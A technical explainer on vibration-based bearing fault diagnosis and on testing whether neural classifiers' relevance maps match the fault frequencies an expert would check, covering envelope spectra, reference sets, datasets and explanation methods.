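# Checking whether a vibration fault classifier relies on the same spectral features as an expert, and what agreement shows

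## How engineers and trained classifiers diagnose faults from vibration

Vibration-based fault diagnosis identifies what is wrong with a rotating machine, such as a motor, pump or gearbox, from the way its housing shakes. An engineer attaches an accelerometer (a sensor that turns acceleration into an electrical signal) to the machine, records for a few seconds, and searches the recording for the repeating patterns that particular defects produce. Researchers have also trained neural networks to label recordings directly, for example as "healthy" or "inner-ring fault". These networks often do very well on test data, but their output doesn't show which parts of the signal determined the label. Explanation methods estimate how much each part of the input contributed to the output, so an engineer can compare the parts that contributed most with the frequencies used in ordinary diagnosis. Judging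 this comparison requires knowing where those frequencies come from and what the network receives as input.

Most of the published work concerns rolling bearings. *Condition Monitoring of Bearing Damage in Electromechanical Drive Systems* (Lessmeier, Kimotho and colleagues, 2016) cites statistics that attribute 40 to 70 percent of failures in electric motors and drive systems to bearing damage. A ball bearing consists of two steel rings with a row of balls between them and a cage that keeps the balls evenly spaced. Usually the inner ring turns with the shaft while the outer ring stays fixed in the housing.

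### From a pit in the metal to a vibration signal

Many bearing problems, including metal fatigue, corrosion and poor lubrication, end in similar damage. Tom (2015), in *A Primer on Vibrational Ball Bearing Feature Generation*, describes how small cracks spread to the surface until a flake of metal breaks off and leaves a pit, called a spall. Every ball that rolls over the pit strikes its edge and sends a short shock into the housing. If the shaft speed is constant, the shocks come at a steady rate, called the fault frequency, which depends only on the bearing's geometry, according to a note by the measurement company Brüel & Kjær. Pits on the outer and inner rings have different fault frequencies, so an engineer can tell from the rate which ring is damaged.

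Each shock makes the housing ring, roughly like a bell struck by a hammer. It rings at its natural frequency, usually thousands of cycles per second, and the ringing dies away within milliseconds. This frequency depends on the mass and stiffness of the metal between the bearing and the sensor. The trade magazine Pumps and Systems (2009) describes it as the carrier that the defect impacts excite. A vibration signal from a damaged bearing therefore involves two quite different frequencies: the carrier frequency, at which the structure rings, and the modulation frequency, at which the ringing restarts. For a local bearing defect, the modulation frequency is the fault frequency.

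Decker, Lebacher and Tresp (2023), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks for Bearing Fault Detection with Vibration Concepts*, write the standard model in three lines:

$$i(t)=\sum_k a(t)\,\delta(t-kT)$$

$$h(t)=e^{-t/\tau}\cos(2\pi f_{\text{res}}\,t)$$

$$x(t)=h(t)*i(t)$$

Here $i(t)$ is a series of idealised, instantaneous knocks $T$ seconds apart, so the fault frequency is $1/T$. Each knock has a strength $a$ that depends on factors such as defect size and load. The function $h(t)$ is the structure's response to a single knock, an oscillation at the carrier frequency $f_{\text{res}}$ that fades at a rate set by $\tau$. The star stands for convolution, which places a copy of $h$ at every knock and adds the copies together.

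Li, Qiu and colleagues (2015), in *Fault diagnosis of rolling element bearings with a spectrum searching method*, simulated a fault with 110 impacts per second, or one about every 9.1 milliseconds, and a carrier frequency of 3,900 Hz. With the decay rate they chose, the ringing loses almost two thirds of its amplitude in 1.1 milliseconds, a little over four oscillations, and falls below a thousandth of its starting value before the next impact. On an ideal machine, the signal would be a series of short bursts with near silence in between. Li and colleagues added noise with ten times the power of the signal because engineers usually have to detect weak impacts under strong noise.

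### Why engineers look at the envelope spectrum

A spectrum shows how much of a signal's power lies at each frequency, and a computer obtains it with the fast Fourier transform (FFT). In the simulated fault, the balls hit the pit 110 times a second, and the spectrum of these evenly spaced knocks has peaks at 110 Hz, 220 Hz, 330 Hz and so on. Convolution in time is multiplication in frequency, so the structure scales each peak by how readily it vibrates at that frequency. With the values of Li and colleagues, the response at 3,900 Hz is about fourteen times the response at 110 Hz. The raw spectrum therefore has a hump around the carrier frequency and very little at the fault frequency, which lies in the low range where the shaft and other machine parts also vibrate.

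The fault frequency is in principle still present under the hump, as the spacing between adjacent teeth, but the balls slip a little as they roll, so the intervals between impacts vary and the teeth smear into one another. The teeth nearest 3,900 Hz are the 35th and 36th multiples of 110 Hz. A one percent change in the impact rate shifts the first tooth by about 1 Hz but the 35th by more than 38 Hz, over a third of the way to the next tooth.

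Engineers get round this by taking the spectrum of the signal's outline instead of the signal itself. The outline, or envelope, is a curve that runs along the tops of the oscillations, rising at every impact and falling as the ringing fades. The usual way to compute it is the Hilbert transform, which produces a copy $\hat{x}(t)$ of the signal with every component shifted by a quarter of a cycle. The envelope is then

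$$e(t)=\sqrt{x(t)^2+\hat{x}(t)^2}$$

and its FFT is the envelope spectrum. *HUST bearing* (2023), which documents another set of bearing recordings, describes this as a fundamental procedure for bearings that run at steady speed. The envelope of the simulated fault rises and falls 110 times a second, so its spectrum has peaks at 110 Hz and the multiples of 110 Hz. The carrier frequency drops out. If the housing rang at 2,700 Hz instead of 3,900 Hz, the peaks would stay where they are, which is a large part of the reason engineers trust them from one machine to the next.

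*Rolling Element Bearing Fault Diagnosis*, by the software company MathWorks, analyzes a real recording of a bearing with a defective inner ring, on a test rig whose shaft turns 25 times a second. At that speed, the bearing's geometry gives a fault frequency of 118.9 Hz. The raw spectrum up to 1,000 Hz shows no clear pattern at that frequency or its multiples, but most of the energy in the envelope spectrum is at those frequencies. A healthy bearing on the same rig shows no significant peaks at the fault frequencies.

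An outer-ring fault on the same rig was harder to diagnose, because noise swamped the impacts and the first envelope spectrum showed no clear peaks either. The peaks appeared only after a filter removed everything outside a 763 Hz wide band around 2.67 kHz. MathWorks chose that band by kurtosis, a statistic that is high when a signal contains sharp spikes. An engineer using an envelope spectrum therefore has to choose which frequency band to analyze, and can miss a fault by choosing the wrong one.

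### Computing the fault frequencies

The fault frequencies follow from how the parts of the bearing move. The inner ring turns at the shaft frequency $f_r$ and the outer ring stands still, so the balls between them roll forward and carry the cage round at a bit less than half the shaft speed. Let $n$ be the number of balls, $d$ the ball diameter, $D$ the pitch diameter (that of the circle through the centres of the balls), and $\phi$ the contact angle, which is zero when the balls press straight outwards. The cage then turns at

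$$f_{\text{cage}}=\frac{f_r}{2}\left(1-\frac{d}{D}\cos\phi\right)$$

In one turn of the cage all $n$ balls pass any given point on the outer ring. Multiplying by $n$ gives the ball pass frequency of the outer ring, or BPFO:

$$\text{BPFO}=\frac{n f_r}{2}\left(1-\frac{d}{D}\cos\phi\right)$$

A point on the inner ring moves in the same direction as the balls and overtakes them. It meets them at a rate set by the difference between shaft speed and cage speed, which gives the ball pass frequency of the inner ring, or BPFI:

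$$\text{BPFI}=\frac{n f_r}{2}\left(1+\frac{d}{D}\cos\phi\right)$$

The two add up to $n f_r$, a quick check on any published pair.

Take the drive-end test bearing of Case Western Reserve University (CWRU), the source of the most widely used recordings in the field. Its BPFO is 3.5848 times the shaft frequency and its BPFI 5.4152 times, according to *Application of Deep Learning for Predictive Maintenance of Oilfield Equipment* (2023), and Li and colleagues give the same values to three decimals. The sum is 9, the number of balls, and $(d/D)\cos\phi$ works out at 0.2034. At 30 revolutions per second:

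$$\text{BPFO}=\frac{9\times 30}{2}\,(1-0.2034)\approx 107.5\ \text{Hz}$$

$$\text{BPFI}=\frac{9\times 30}{2}\,(1+0.2034)\approx 162.5\ \text{Hz}$$

Measured frequencies come close to these predictions. Lessmeier and colleagues at Paderborn University used bearings with eight balls, a ball diameter of 6.75 mm, a pitch diameter of 28.55 mm and a contact angle of zero. At 25 revolutions per second, the formulas give 76.4 and 123.6 Hz, and the measured envelope spectra have peaks at 76.25 and 123.3 Hz.

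Inner-ring faults also produce sidebands in the spectrum, which are smaller peaks on either side of a main peak, at a distance of one shaft frequency or a multiple of it. They arise because a pit on the inner ring travels with the shaft, in and out of the zone where the load presses the balls hardest against the ring, so the impacts grow and weaken once per revolution. *Optimized Spectral Fault Receptive Fields for Diagnosis-Informed Prognosis* (2025) describes this as an additional modulation at the shaft frequency. Lessmeier and colleagues found such sidebands around their 123.3 Hz peak, at steps of 25 Hz. A pit on the outer ring stays at the same place relative to the load, so an engineer who finds a peak at BPFO expects its multiples but no strong sidebands. Not every fault produces such a clear pattern. *Attention-embedded Quadratic Network (Qttention) for Effective and Interpretable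 Bearing Fault Diagnosis* (2022) reports that the fault frequency of a damaged ball is hard to find even in the CWRU data.

### Imbalance and gear faults

An unbalanced rotor has a heavy side that pulls on the shaft once per revolution, so the engineer looks for a raised peak at the shaft frequency in the ordinary spectrum. According to Reliabilityweb's *Get Your Bearings!*, misalignment shows up at one and two times the shaft frequency. Neither fault requires envelope analysis, because both shake the machine directly at a low frequency.

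Even healthy gears vibrate at the meshing frequency, which is the number of teeth multiplied by the shaft frequency. A gear with 20 teeth on a shaft that turns 30 times a second meshes at 600 Hz. A cracked tooth disturbs this vibration once per revolution, so the engineer looks for sidebands at 570 and 630 Hz and checks whether they grow over time. In *From Noise to Prognosis*, Berrouche (2026) applies similar knowledge to gearboxes by calculating the share of the whole spectrum that falls on multiples of a fundamental frequency, counting multiples up to twice the number of teeth.

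### What a neural classifier receives and how it learns

A classifier does not need any of these formulas. Its designer chooses a form of input and supplies examples with labels.

The simplest input is the raw signal, cut into segments of fixed length. Decker and colleagues cut the CWRU recordings, sampled 48,000 times per second, into segments of 3,000 or 9,000 samples. The shorter segment lasts 62.5 milliseconds, long enough for six or seven outer-ring impacts at 107.5 Hz. A designer can instead supply the spectrum of each segment. The segment length then determines the spacing between frequencies in the spectrum, which is 16 Hz for 3,000 samples and about 5 Hz for 9,000. Mey and Neufeld (2022), in *Explainable AI Algorithms for Vibration Data-based Fault Detection*, gave their networks spectra of short stretches recorded at different shaft speeds. In a second version, they rescaled the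 frequency axis by the shaft speed, so that 1 always means once per revolution. Short-time spectra placed side by side form a time-frequency image, which researchers have given to the kind of network used to recognise photographs.

The envelope spectrum can also be the input, which would put the engineer's peaks directly on the input axis, but designers seldom choose it. *Does Your Model Think Like an Engineer?* (2023) refers to a survey of 80 deep learning approaches to bearing faults and notes that their designers mostly trained them on raw time or frequency data. A network trained this way can rely on BPFO only if its layers compute something equivalent to an envelope. They may do so, but the design doesn't guarantee it.

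Training works the same way for every form of input. Vieira, Bauler and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a more realistic evaluation of machine learning models*, set it out in general terms. The training set consists of $N$ recordings $x_i$ with their correct labels $y_i$. The network $f_\theta$ has a large number of adjustable parameters $\theta$, and a loss function $L$ measures how far its output is from the correct label. Training searches for the parameters that make the average loss as small as possible:

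$$R(\theta)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}L\big(f_\theta(x_i),\,y_i\big)$$

Afterwards the researchers run the network on a test set of recordings not used in training and report the share it labels correctly. Decker and colleagues used 60 percent of their segments to train each network, 20 percent to choose among its versions and 20 percent to test it.

The loss formula contains outputs and labels but no term for frequencies. Any feature of the signal that separates the labels reduces the loss, whether or not an engineer would recognise it as a sign of the fault. Test accuracy doesn't show which features a network uses either, because two networks that give the same answers get the same score even if they use different features.

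The simulated fault has a carrier frequency of 3,900 Hz and a fault frequency of 110 Hz. If the healthy recordings contain only background noise, a network could detect the fault by measuring either how much energy lies near 3,900 Hz or how strongly the signal repeats 110 times a second. Either method could label every recording from that machine correctly. On a second machine, whose housing rings at 2,700 Hz, a network using the first method would miss the fault and one using the second would still find it, but testing only on recordings from the first machine would not reveal this. Mey and Neufeld make the general point that a network can be right for the wrong reasons without anyone noticing until it is used on new data.

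Decker and colleagues trained five networks of very different design, from a small early image-recognition network to a transformer, and all five reached high accuracy on the CWRU data. They therefore asked whether the networks also solved the task in the same way, which the accuracies could not show. The accuracies may also be inflated, since Vieira and colleagues found that most studies in the field overstate accuracy by testing on bearings that also supplied training data.

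A MathWorks classifier applies two thresholds to the logarithm of the ratio of the envelope spectrum's amplitude at BPFI to its amplitude at BPFO. It labels a recording as an inner-ring fault if the value is above 0.5, as an outer-ring fault if it is at or below −1.5, and as healthy if it is in between. MathWorks set the thresholds on 14 recordings, and the rule labelled all six test recordings correctly. Six recordings are thin evidence that it would work elsewhere, but its cues are written into the rule, whereas a neural network's cues have to be found.

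### The CWRU and Paderborn datasets

Two public collections of recordings recur throughout this literature. Researchers at Case Western Reserve University (CWRU) made the older one by running a 2-horsepower electric motor with deliberately damaged bearings. According to the university's *Bearing Data Center*, they used electric sparks to erode single pits, 0.007 to 0.040 inches in diameter, into the inner ring, the outer ring or a ball. They recorded at loads from 0 to 3 horsepower and speeds from 1,797 down to 1,720 revolutions per minute. These speeds are about 29 to 30 revolutions per second, so the worked values above apply almost unchanged. According to the university's *Apparatus & Procedures*, the accelerometers sat on the motor housing at both ends of the shaft and were sampled 12,000 times per second, with additional recordings at 48,000 for drive-end faults.

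Lessmeier and colleagues built the Paderborn dataset mainly to find out whether the current drawn by a motor could reveal bearing damage, and recorded the vibration of the bearing housing as a reference. Of the 32 bearings, six are healthy, 12 have artificial damage from spark erosion, drilling or an engraving tool, and 14 have real damage, mostly fatigue pits, from tests in which heavy load and thin oil wore the bearings out early. Each bearing ran under four combinations of speed, torque and radial force, with 20 four-second recordings per combination at 64,000 samples per second. Unlike the CWRU dataset, this one includes real damage. Lessmeier and colleagues suspected that eroded and drilled defects, with their abrupt edges, correspond poorly to the damage that bearings suffer in service, and researchers can use their data to train a network on artificial faults and test it on real ones.

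### The question

Both collections document the bearing geometry and the shaft speed, so anyone can compute BPFO and BPFI for a recording of a ring fault and know which peaks an expert would check. We can then ask whether a trained classifier that labels a recording as an outer-ring fault would give that label a lower score if the modulation at BPFO and its multiples were weaker and everything else in the recording stayed the same. If it would, may an engineer conclude only that the classifier relied on the expert's frequencies in this recording, or also that it will recognise the same fault in another bearing on another machine?

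## Writing down what the expert would look for

To test whether a classifier relies on the expert's frequencies, an engineer first needs a list of them. A reference set is such a list, with a tolerance for each frequency. The engineer should write it before looking at the relevance map, the set of scores that an explanation method produces for a recording.

### Why the list has to come first

An engineer who sees the map before writing down what to look for can find a reason for almost any peak in it. For the CWRU drive-end bearing at 30 revolutions per second, the range below 500 Hz contains 16 multiples of the shaft frequency, four of BPFO and three of BPFI (counting each frequency itself as the first). Each multiple of BPFI can also have sidebands one and two shaft frequencies away on either side. An engineer could reasonably expect any of these in an envelope spectrum. With a tolerance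 of 2 percent around each, they cover just over half of the range, so a peak placed there at random would match at least one of them more than half the time. Damage to the balls or the cage would add further candidates. With the same tolerance, the four multiples of BPFO alone cover less than 9 percent of the range.

If the engineer would have found a reason for the peak wherever it appeared, finding one is very little evidence about the classifier, even if the reason is honest and correct.

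Blind trials of human diagnosis use the same precaution. *Wind Turbine Gearbox Condition Monitoring Round Robin Study* (Sheng, 2012) describes a trial in which the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory sent vibration recordings from a damaged gearbox to 16 partners, seven universities and nine from the private sector. The partners had two months to work out what was wrong, and the laboratory disclosed the damage only after they had submitted their answers. But the list used for marking was drawn up later still, when the partners agreed that vibration analysis should be able to detect seven of the 12 kinds of damage a workshop had found on taking the gearbox apart. By then they knew the damage and their own answers, and a list drawn up at that point can easily be biased towards what people happened to find.

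### Harmonics, sidebands and tolerance

*Does Your Model Think Like an Engineer?* lists BPFO and its ten harmonics (whole multiples) in the envelope spectrum as the reference set for outer-ring faults. Each has a tolerance of 2 percent because measured fault frequencies can differ from the computed ones by about that much.

Others choose fewer harmonics. Ooijevaar, Pichler and colleagues, in *A Comparison of Vibration based Bearing Fault Diagnostic Methods*, describe a method from the Belgian research centre Flanders Make that adds up only the first four:

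$$F=\sum_{k=1}^{4}\frac{\text{SES}[k\nu_b]}{\text{SES}[0]}$$

SES is the squared envelope spectrum (the spectrum of the square of the signal's outline), and $\nu_b$ is the fault frequency in question. Dividing by the value at frequency zero makes loud and quiet recordings comparable.

There are two reasons to keep the list of harmonics short. First, a tolerance set in percent gets wider in hertz with every multiple. At 30 revolutions per second, the window around BPFO in the CWRU data is 4.3 Hz wide, and the window around its eleventh multiple is 47 Hz wide. From the seventh multiple on, each window is wider than the shaft frequency and so always contains a multiple of it, which means that a classifier relying on shaft multiples would be credited with relying on BPFO. Second, more windows cover more of the spectrum, which raises the chance level, the score that an uninformative map would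 get. Eleven windows cover nearly a quarter of the spectrum up to the end of the last one, compared with a tenth for four windows.

The tolerance can often be tighter than 2 percent. The peaks that Lessmeier and colleagues measured at Paderborn lay within about a quarter of a percent of the computed values. An engineer could measure this deviation on some recordings from a rig and set the tolerance for the rest accordingly. The computed values also depend on the shaft speed. In the CWRU recordings, the speed falls as the load increases, which lowers BPFO from 107.4 to 102.8 Hz. A reference set computed only for the highest speed would miss the fault frequency in the slowest recordings by more than twice the 2 percent tolerance.

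For an inner-ring fault, the set should include the sidebands one shaft frequency either side of BPFI, at 132.5 and 192.5 Hz in the CWRU example. The fault itself produces them, so leaving them out would penalize a classifier for using good evidence. The set for an outer-ring fault doesn't need sidebands, since strong ones would make an engineer doubt the diagnosis.

### Segments that are too short

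A spectrum consists of bins, evenly spaced frequencies at which the computer reports a value. Their spacing is the sampling rate divided by the number of samples. For a CWRU segment of 2,000 samples, recorded 12,000 times per second, it is

$$\Delta f=\frac{12{,}000}{2{,}000}=6\ \text{Hz}$$

which is wider than the whole 4.3 Hz window around BPFO. The table gives the windows at 30 revolutions per second and the bins that fall inside them.

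| Component | Frequency (Hz) | Window at ±2% (Hz) | 6 Hz bins inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| BPFO | 107.5 | 105.4–109.7 | 108 |
| BPFI | 162.5 | 159.2–165.7 | 162 |
| 2 × BPFO | 215.1 | 210.8–219.4 | 216 |
| 3 × BPFO | 322.6 | 316.2–329.1 | 318, 324 |
| 2 × BPFI | 324.9 | 318.4–331.4 | 324, 330 |
| 4 × BPFO | 430.2 | 421.6–438.8 | 426, 432, 438 |
| 3 × BPFI | 487.4 | 477.6–497.1 | 480, 486, 492 |

One bin falls inside the BPFO window, but only by chance. At 1,770 revolutions per minute, the window runs from 103.6 to 107.9 Hz and contains no bin, since the nearest are at 102 and 108 Hz. Even a bin inside the window collects vibration from about 3 Hz on either side and some from further away, so relevance at 108 Hz may have nothing to do with BPFO.

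Widening the window to include the neighbouring bins makes the problem worse, because the second lower sideband of BPFI (162.5 − 2 × 30 = 102.5 Hz) falls in the bin at 102 Hz. The engineer would then count evidence of an inner-ring fault as evidence of an outer-ring fault. Zero-padding the segment before the transform gives more closely spaced bins, but it only interpolates between existing values.

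Longer segments would solve this. One second of signal, or 12,000 samples, gives bins 1 Hz apart and puts four or five of them in the BPFO window. But each CWRU recording lasts only about ten seconds, so it would yield ten training segments instead of 60. The segments also have to be lengthened before training, because a classifier that received a sixth of a second could hardly have told 102.5 from 107.5 Hz, even if an engineer can compute a finer spectrum from the full recording afterwards.

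The published reference set is subject to the same limit. *Does Your Model Think Like an Engineer?* used Paderborn segments of 16,000 samples at 64,000 samples per second, which gives bins 4 Hz apart. At 1,500 revolutions per minute, the BPFO window runs from 74.8 to 77.9 Hz and contains the bin at 76 Hz. At 900 revolutions per minute, the lower of the two speeds in the experiment, the window runs from 44.9 to 46.7 Hz and falls between the bins at 44 and 48 Hz. Applied literally, the 2 percent rule drops BPFO itself from the set at that speed and keeps only its harmonics.

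Slow bearings are harder still. CMMNO's *Industrial Contest Results* (2014), from a conference on condition monitoring, concern a wind turbine with a damaged bearing on its low-speed shaft. A video inspection had already confirmed and located the damage, but it did not show up in the usual vibration indicators, including the envelope spectrum. It became visible only in a long signal. The organisers concluded that such faults release little energy, and that finding them also requires order tracking, a correction for changes in shaft speed.

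### Frequencies that coincide

In the table, the third multiple of BPFO and the second multiple of BPFI are 2.3 Hz (0.7 percent) apart. Their windows overlap almost entirely and share the bin at 324 Hz, so weight there can't show whether the classifier relied on a sign of outer-ring or inner-ring damage.

Recording at another speed doesn't help, because the two frequencies are always 10.75 and 10.83 times the shaft frequency. A segment of half a second or more would separate the peaks, but the windows would still overlap until the tolerance fell to about a third of a percent. The overlap recurs at every multiple of the pair, including the sixth and ninth harmonics of BPFO. It is better to list these frequencies separately, as evidence of a ring fault that doesn't identify the ring. The comparison between the two faults can then use the first, second, fourth and fifth multiples of BPFO and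 the odd multiples of BPFI.

Each type of bearing has its own coincidences between frequencies, and the engineer should look for them before scoring anything. In the Paderborn bearings, BPFO is 3.054 times the shaft frequency, so three times the shaft frequency is 1.8 percent lower, just inside the tolerance. At 1,500 revolutions per minute, the two frequencies are 76.4 and 75.0 Hz. Lessmeier and colleagues could tell them apart because their recordings last four seconds, but with bins 4 Hz apart, both fall in the 76 Hz bin. The multiple of the shaft frequency is the less likely cue, since healthy machines produce it too, but a high score on that reference set can't rule out that the classifier relies on it.

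### The carrier band

An envelope spectrum depends on how the engineer processes the signal beforehand, especially on which frequency band they isolate. In the MathWorks example, the outer-ring fault became visible only after filtering. *Does Your Model Think Like an Engineer?* takes the envelope of the whole signal, which is a reasonable baseline. Ooijevaar and colleagues describe the Flanders Make method, which removes gear and shaft vibrations, then suppresses random noise and sharpens the impacts before computing the spectrum. These procedures can produce different peaks from the same recording.

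The reference set should therefore state the processing as well as the frequencies. An engineer who chooses the band after seeing the map can try one band after another until a peak appears where the map shows high weight. A fixed rule, such as always using the whole signal or always using the band with the highest kurtosis, prevents this.

The carrier band also belongs in the reference set, scored separately from BPFO and BPFI. Decker and colleagues wrote down the expert's expectation as simulated high-frequency resonances instead of a list of fault frequencies. From these they derived concept activation vectors, which are directions in a network's internal activity that correspond to a chosen characteristic of the input. An engineer would accept ringing at the 3,900 Hz carrier frequency as a sign that something is striking the structure. But damage to the inner or the outer ring can excite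 the same resonance, and its frequency depends on the housing. Without separate scoring, a classifier that only measures how strongly the housing rings would seem to have located the fault.

### What counts as evidence for "healthy"

An engineer recognizes a healthy bearing by the absence of fault peaks, so there is no frequency to list for it. *Does Your Model Think Like an Engineer?* avoids this problem by scoring only signals that the networks classified as faulty.

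Relevance maps are poor at showing that a classifier relied on the absence of a peak. Many explanation methods score a component of the input by multiplying its amplitude by the network's sensitivity to it. If the signal has almost no amplitude at BPFO, the score there is close to zero, even if the missing peak is the whole reason for the label. The map then highlights other components, and a simple comparison would record this as disagreement with the expert.

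Engineers can define the absence of a fault with a threshold. The Flanders Make method, for example, computes the feature $F$ for recordings of healthy bearings, fits a statistical distribution to the values and takes its 96th percentile as a baseline. It raises the alarm when $F$ for a new recording exceeds twice that baseline, and anything below that level counts as healthy. This suggests writing the missing entry as a prediction about what would change the classifier's output. If the classifier uses the same criterion for health as an engineer, adding modulation at BPFO or BPFI should lower its score for "healthy", and removing unrelated parts of the signal should make little difference.

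The CWRU data make the problem worse. Rosa, Braga and Silva (2024), in *Benchmarking deep learning models for bearing fault diagnosis using the CWRU dataset*, point out that all the healthy recordings come from one pair of bearings. These recordings exist only at 48,000 samples per second, so Rosa and colleagues had to convert them to match the 12,000-sample-per-second fault recordings they used. A network could learn to recognise that pair of bearings, or traces of the conversion, without using fault peaks.

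Rosa and colleagues dropped the "healthy" label. Their network gives separate yes-or-no answers for inner-ring, outer-ring and ball faults, and a bearing counts as healthy if all three are no. They train each answer using recordings of the other faults as negative examples, so they can keep all the healthy recordings for testing. This improves the check against an expert because each answer has its own reference set. A "no" for the outer ring should depend on what is missing at BPFO, regardless of what is present at BPFI.

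Engineers often judge a machine's health by comparing the machine with its own past, and a classifier that receives one segment at a time can't do that. All 16 gearbox partners eventually wanted data from the gearbox in its healthy state, according to Sheng, and the laboratory later supplied some spectra.

### How far to trust the expert

The engineer's method, which all of this treats as the standard, sometimes fails. In 2015 Smith and Randall applied three established diagnostic techniques to the whole CWRU dataset, which researchers had been using to test new methods without any agreed benchmark. *Does Your Model Think Like an Engineer?* cites their study as evidence that such techniques have limited success even in the laboratory.

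It also measures the limitation for the Paderborn data, using a simple rule in place of the engineer. The rule reports an outer-ring fault when the share of envelope-spectrum energy at BPFO and its harmonics exceeds a threshold. On artificial damage, it found 82 percent of the faulty signals, and 5 percent of its alarms were false. On real damage at the same speed, it found 75 percent, and 30 percent of its alarms were false. These figures may overstate the rule's performance, because the threshold was the best one for each data set. However, a human engineer would do more than apply a threshold, for instance by trying other frequency bands.

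Human analysts have trouble with harder machines too. In the gearbox trial, the best of the 16 partners found five of the seven kinds of damage, and most partners had more misses than false alarms. The gearbox had run short of oil, and much of the damage was scuffing, corrosion and overheating, which don't produce the clean series of impacts that a pit does. Leclère, André and colleagues (2025) report on a contest in which several teams tried to diagnose a bearing from video, in *Video-based diagnosis of a rolling element bearing using a high-speed camera*. None of the teams got it right, but Leclère and colleagues reached the correct diagnosis by combining the teams' results, which suggests that the teams made different mistakes. Video is an unusual source of vibration data, so the failure rate may not carry over to accelerometers.

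No published study seems to have measured how often individual vibration analysts agree when they read the same recordings independently. The closest is a trial by SymphonyAI, a company that sells diagnostic software, which Speyers describes in *Can automation of diagnostics make a difference?* Three engineers with two to four years' experience analyzed data from 332 machines. For each machine, they had a baseline from when it was in good health and a list of the frequencies to expect. Judged against a senior engineer with 15 years' experience, they were right about 78 percent of the time on average, and the company's software was right 86 percent of the time.

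The comparison with the software is unfair because the senior engineer produced the standard by correcting the software's own reports. Someone who starts from an existing answer will probably keep more of it than they would have written themselves, which is also why the relevance map should be hidden from the expert. The errors are more informative. In 93 percent of cases, they were between slight and moderate severity, which seldom affects whether anyone repairs the machine. But two thirds of the faults that the three engineers missed were in machines with more than one fault. Speyers takes this to mean that people find the main problem and then stop looking. A reference set written for that main problem would also omit the second fault, and a classifier that detected it would score badly.

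An engineer can allow for some of this when writing the reference set. They can record whether the expert's own test detects the fault in each signal, because a classifier can't rely on a peak at BPFO that isn't there. *Does Your Model Think Like an Engineer?* does this with its threshold rule and scores detectable and undetectable faults separately. The engineer can also have two or three analysts write their sets independently. If the analysts list different harmonics or choose different carrier bands, a classifier's score may depend as much on whose set it is compared with as on what the classifier does.

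## Computing which frequencies the classifier relied on

Once the reference set exists, the engineer needs a relevance map that scores the same frequencies. Explanation methods score the classifier's inputs, and most classifiers in this field take the raw signal, so a method applied in the ordinary way returns thousands of scores for individual acceleration values. To get a score for a frequency such as BPFO, the engineer has to choose an explanation method and a way to convert its scores from time samples to frequencies.

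### Five explanation methods

All five methods explain a single number, the classifier's score $f(x)$ for one label on one recording $x$. The label might be "outer-ring fault".

Grad-CAM comes from image recognition and works on convolutional networks, which slide small filters along the input. Each filter in a layer produces a channel, a record of how strongly it responded at each position. If $A^k_j$ is the response of channel $k$ at position $j$, and the layer has $J$ positions, then

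$$\alpha_k=\frac{1}{J}\sum_{j}\frac{\partial f}{\partial A^k_j},\qquad G_j=\max\Big(0,\ \sum_k\alpha_kA^k_j\Big)$$

The number $G_j$ is high where the channels that raise the score responded strongly. Its resolution is coarse because late layers have few positions. *CS-SHAP* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested Grad-CAM on a network that reduces 2,000 samples to 13 positions before its last convolutional stage. At 10,000 samples per second, each position covers about 15 milliseconds, so Grad-CAM can't separate impacts 10 milliseconds apart.

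Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the score and passes it back through the network one layer at a time. Vielhaben, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2023), in *Explainable AI for Time Series via Virtual Inspection Layers*, give the general rule:

$$R_i=\sum_j\frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'}z_{i'j}}\,R_j$$

Here $R_j$ is the relevance of unit $j$ in the upper layer, and $z_{ij}$ is the contribution of unit $i$ in the layer below to unit $j$, usually its activation times the connecting weight. $R_i$ is the part of the score the rule assigns to unit $i$. If three inputs contribute 3, −1 and 2 to a unit whose relevance is 4, they receive relevances of 3, −1 and 2. Frommholz, Seipel and colleagues (2023), in *XAI-based Comparison of Input Representations for Audio Event Classification*, read positive values as evidence for the label and negative values as evidence against it. In convolutional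 layers they used a variant that counts only positive contributions. The same three inputs would then receive 2.4, 0 and 1.6, and the map would no longer show the evidence against the label.

Integrated gradients (IG) compares the recording with a baseline $x'$, an input that is meant to contain no information, such as a signal of all zeros. It moves from the baseline to the recording in a straight line and adds up the score's sensitivity to each feature along the way. In the notation of Kechris, Dan and Atienza (2025), in *Time series saliency maps*, with small changes:

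$$\mathrm{IG}_i=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\Big(x'+t\,(x-x')\Big)\,dt$$

This is feature $i$'s share of the difference between the recording's score and the baseline's score. The shares add up exactly to that difference, a property called completeness.

LIME needs no access to the inside of the network. It makes many altered copies of the recording, each with some features replaced, and fits a simple linear formula to the scores they get:

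$$\min_{w}\ \sum_m\pi_m\Big(f(x^{(m)})-w_0-\sum_iw_i\,s_{mi}\Big)^2$$

The switch $s_{mi}$ is 1 if copy $m$ keeps feature $i$ and 0 if it doesn't. The weight $\pi_m$ is larger for copies that resemble the original. The coefficient $w_i$ estimates how much the score rises when a copy keeps feature $i$ instead of replacing it. LIME usually also penalizes formulas that use many features.

SHAP uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among the members of a team. For $d$ features, which together form the set $U$, it is

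$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq U\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\Big(v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\Big)$$

where $v(S)$ is the average score when the features in $S$ keep their values and the rest take values from other recordings. The result is the average change in the score when feature $i$ joins, over all orders in which the features could join. Suppose a classifier gives a score of 6 only if a signal both rings at the carrier frequency and repeats at BPFO, and otherwise 0. Removing either property costs 6 points, so a method that only removed features would hand out 12 points in total. In the Shapley calculation, whichever property joins first adds nothing and the second adds 6, so each gets 3.

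The number of subsets doubles with each added feature. Twenty features have over a million subsets, and a vibration segment has thousands of samples. SHAP software therefore uses only some of the possible feature orders, but it is still slow. *SHapley Estimated Explanation (SHEP)* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2025) evaluates only two cases per feature: removing it from the complete input, and adding it to an input from which everything else is missing. It also groups neighbouring features into patches and gives each patch a single score. However, patches can ruin a comparison with a reference set. In a CWRU segment of 2,000 samples, a patch of ten neighbouring frequency bins can include both BPFO and BPFI.

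| Method | Access needed | Comparison point | Work per recording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | Responses and gradients of a convolutional layer | None | One pass forward, one back |
| LRP | All weights and activations | None stated, but a rule for each layer | One pass forward, one back |
| IG | Gradients | One baseline input | One gradient per step along the line |
| LIME | Output only | A replacement for each feature | Often hundreds or thousands of model calls |
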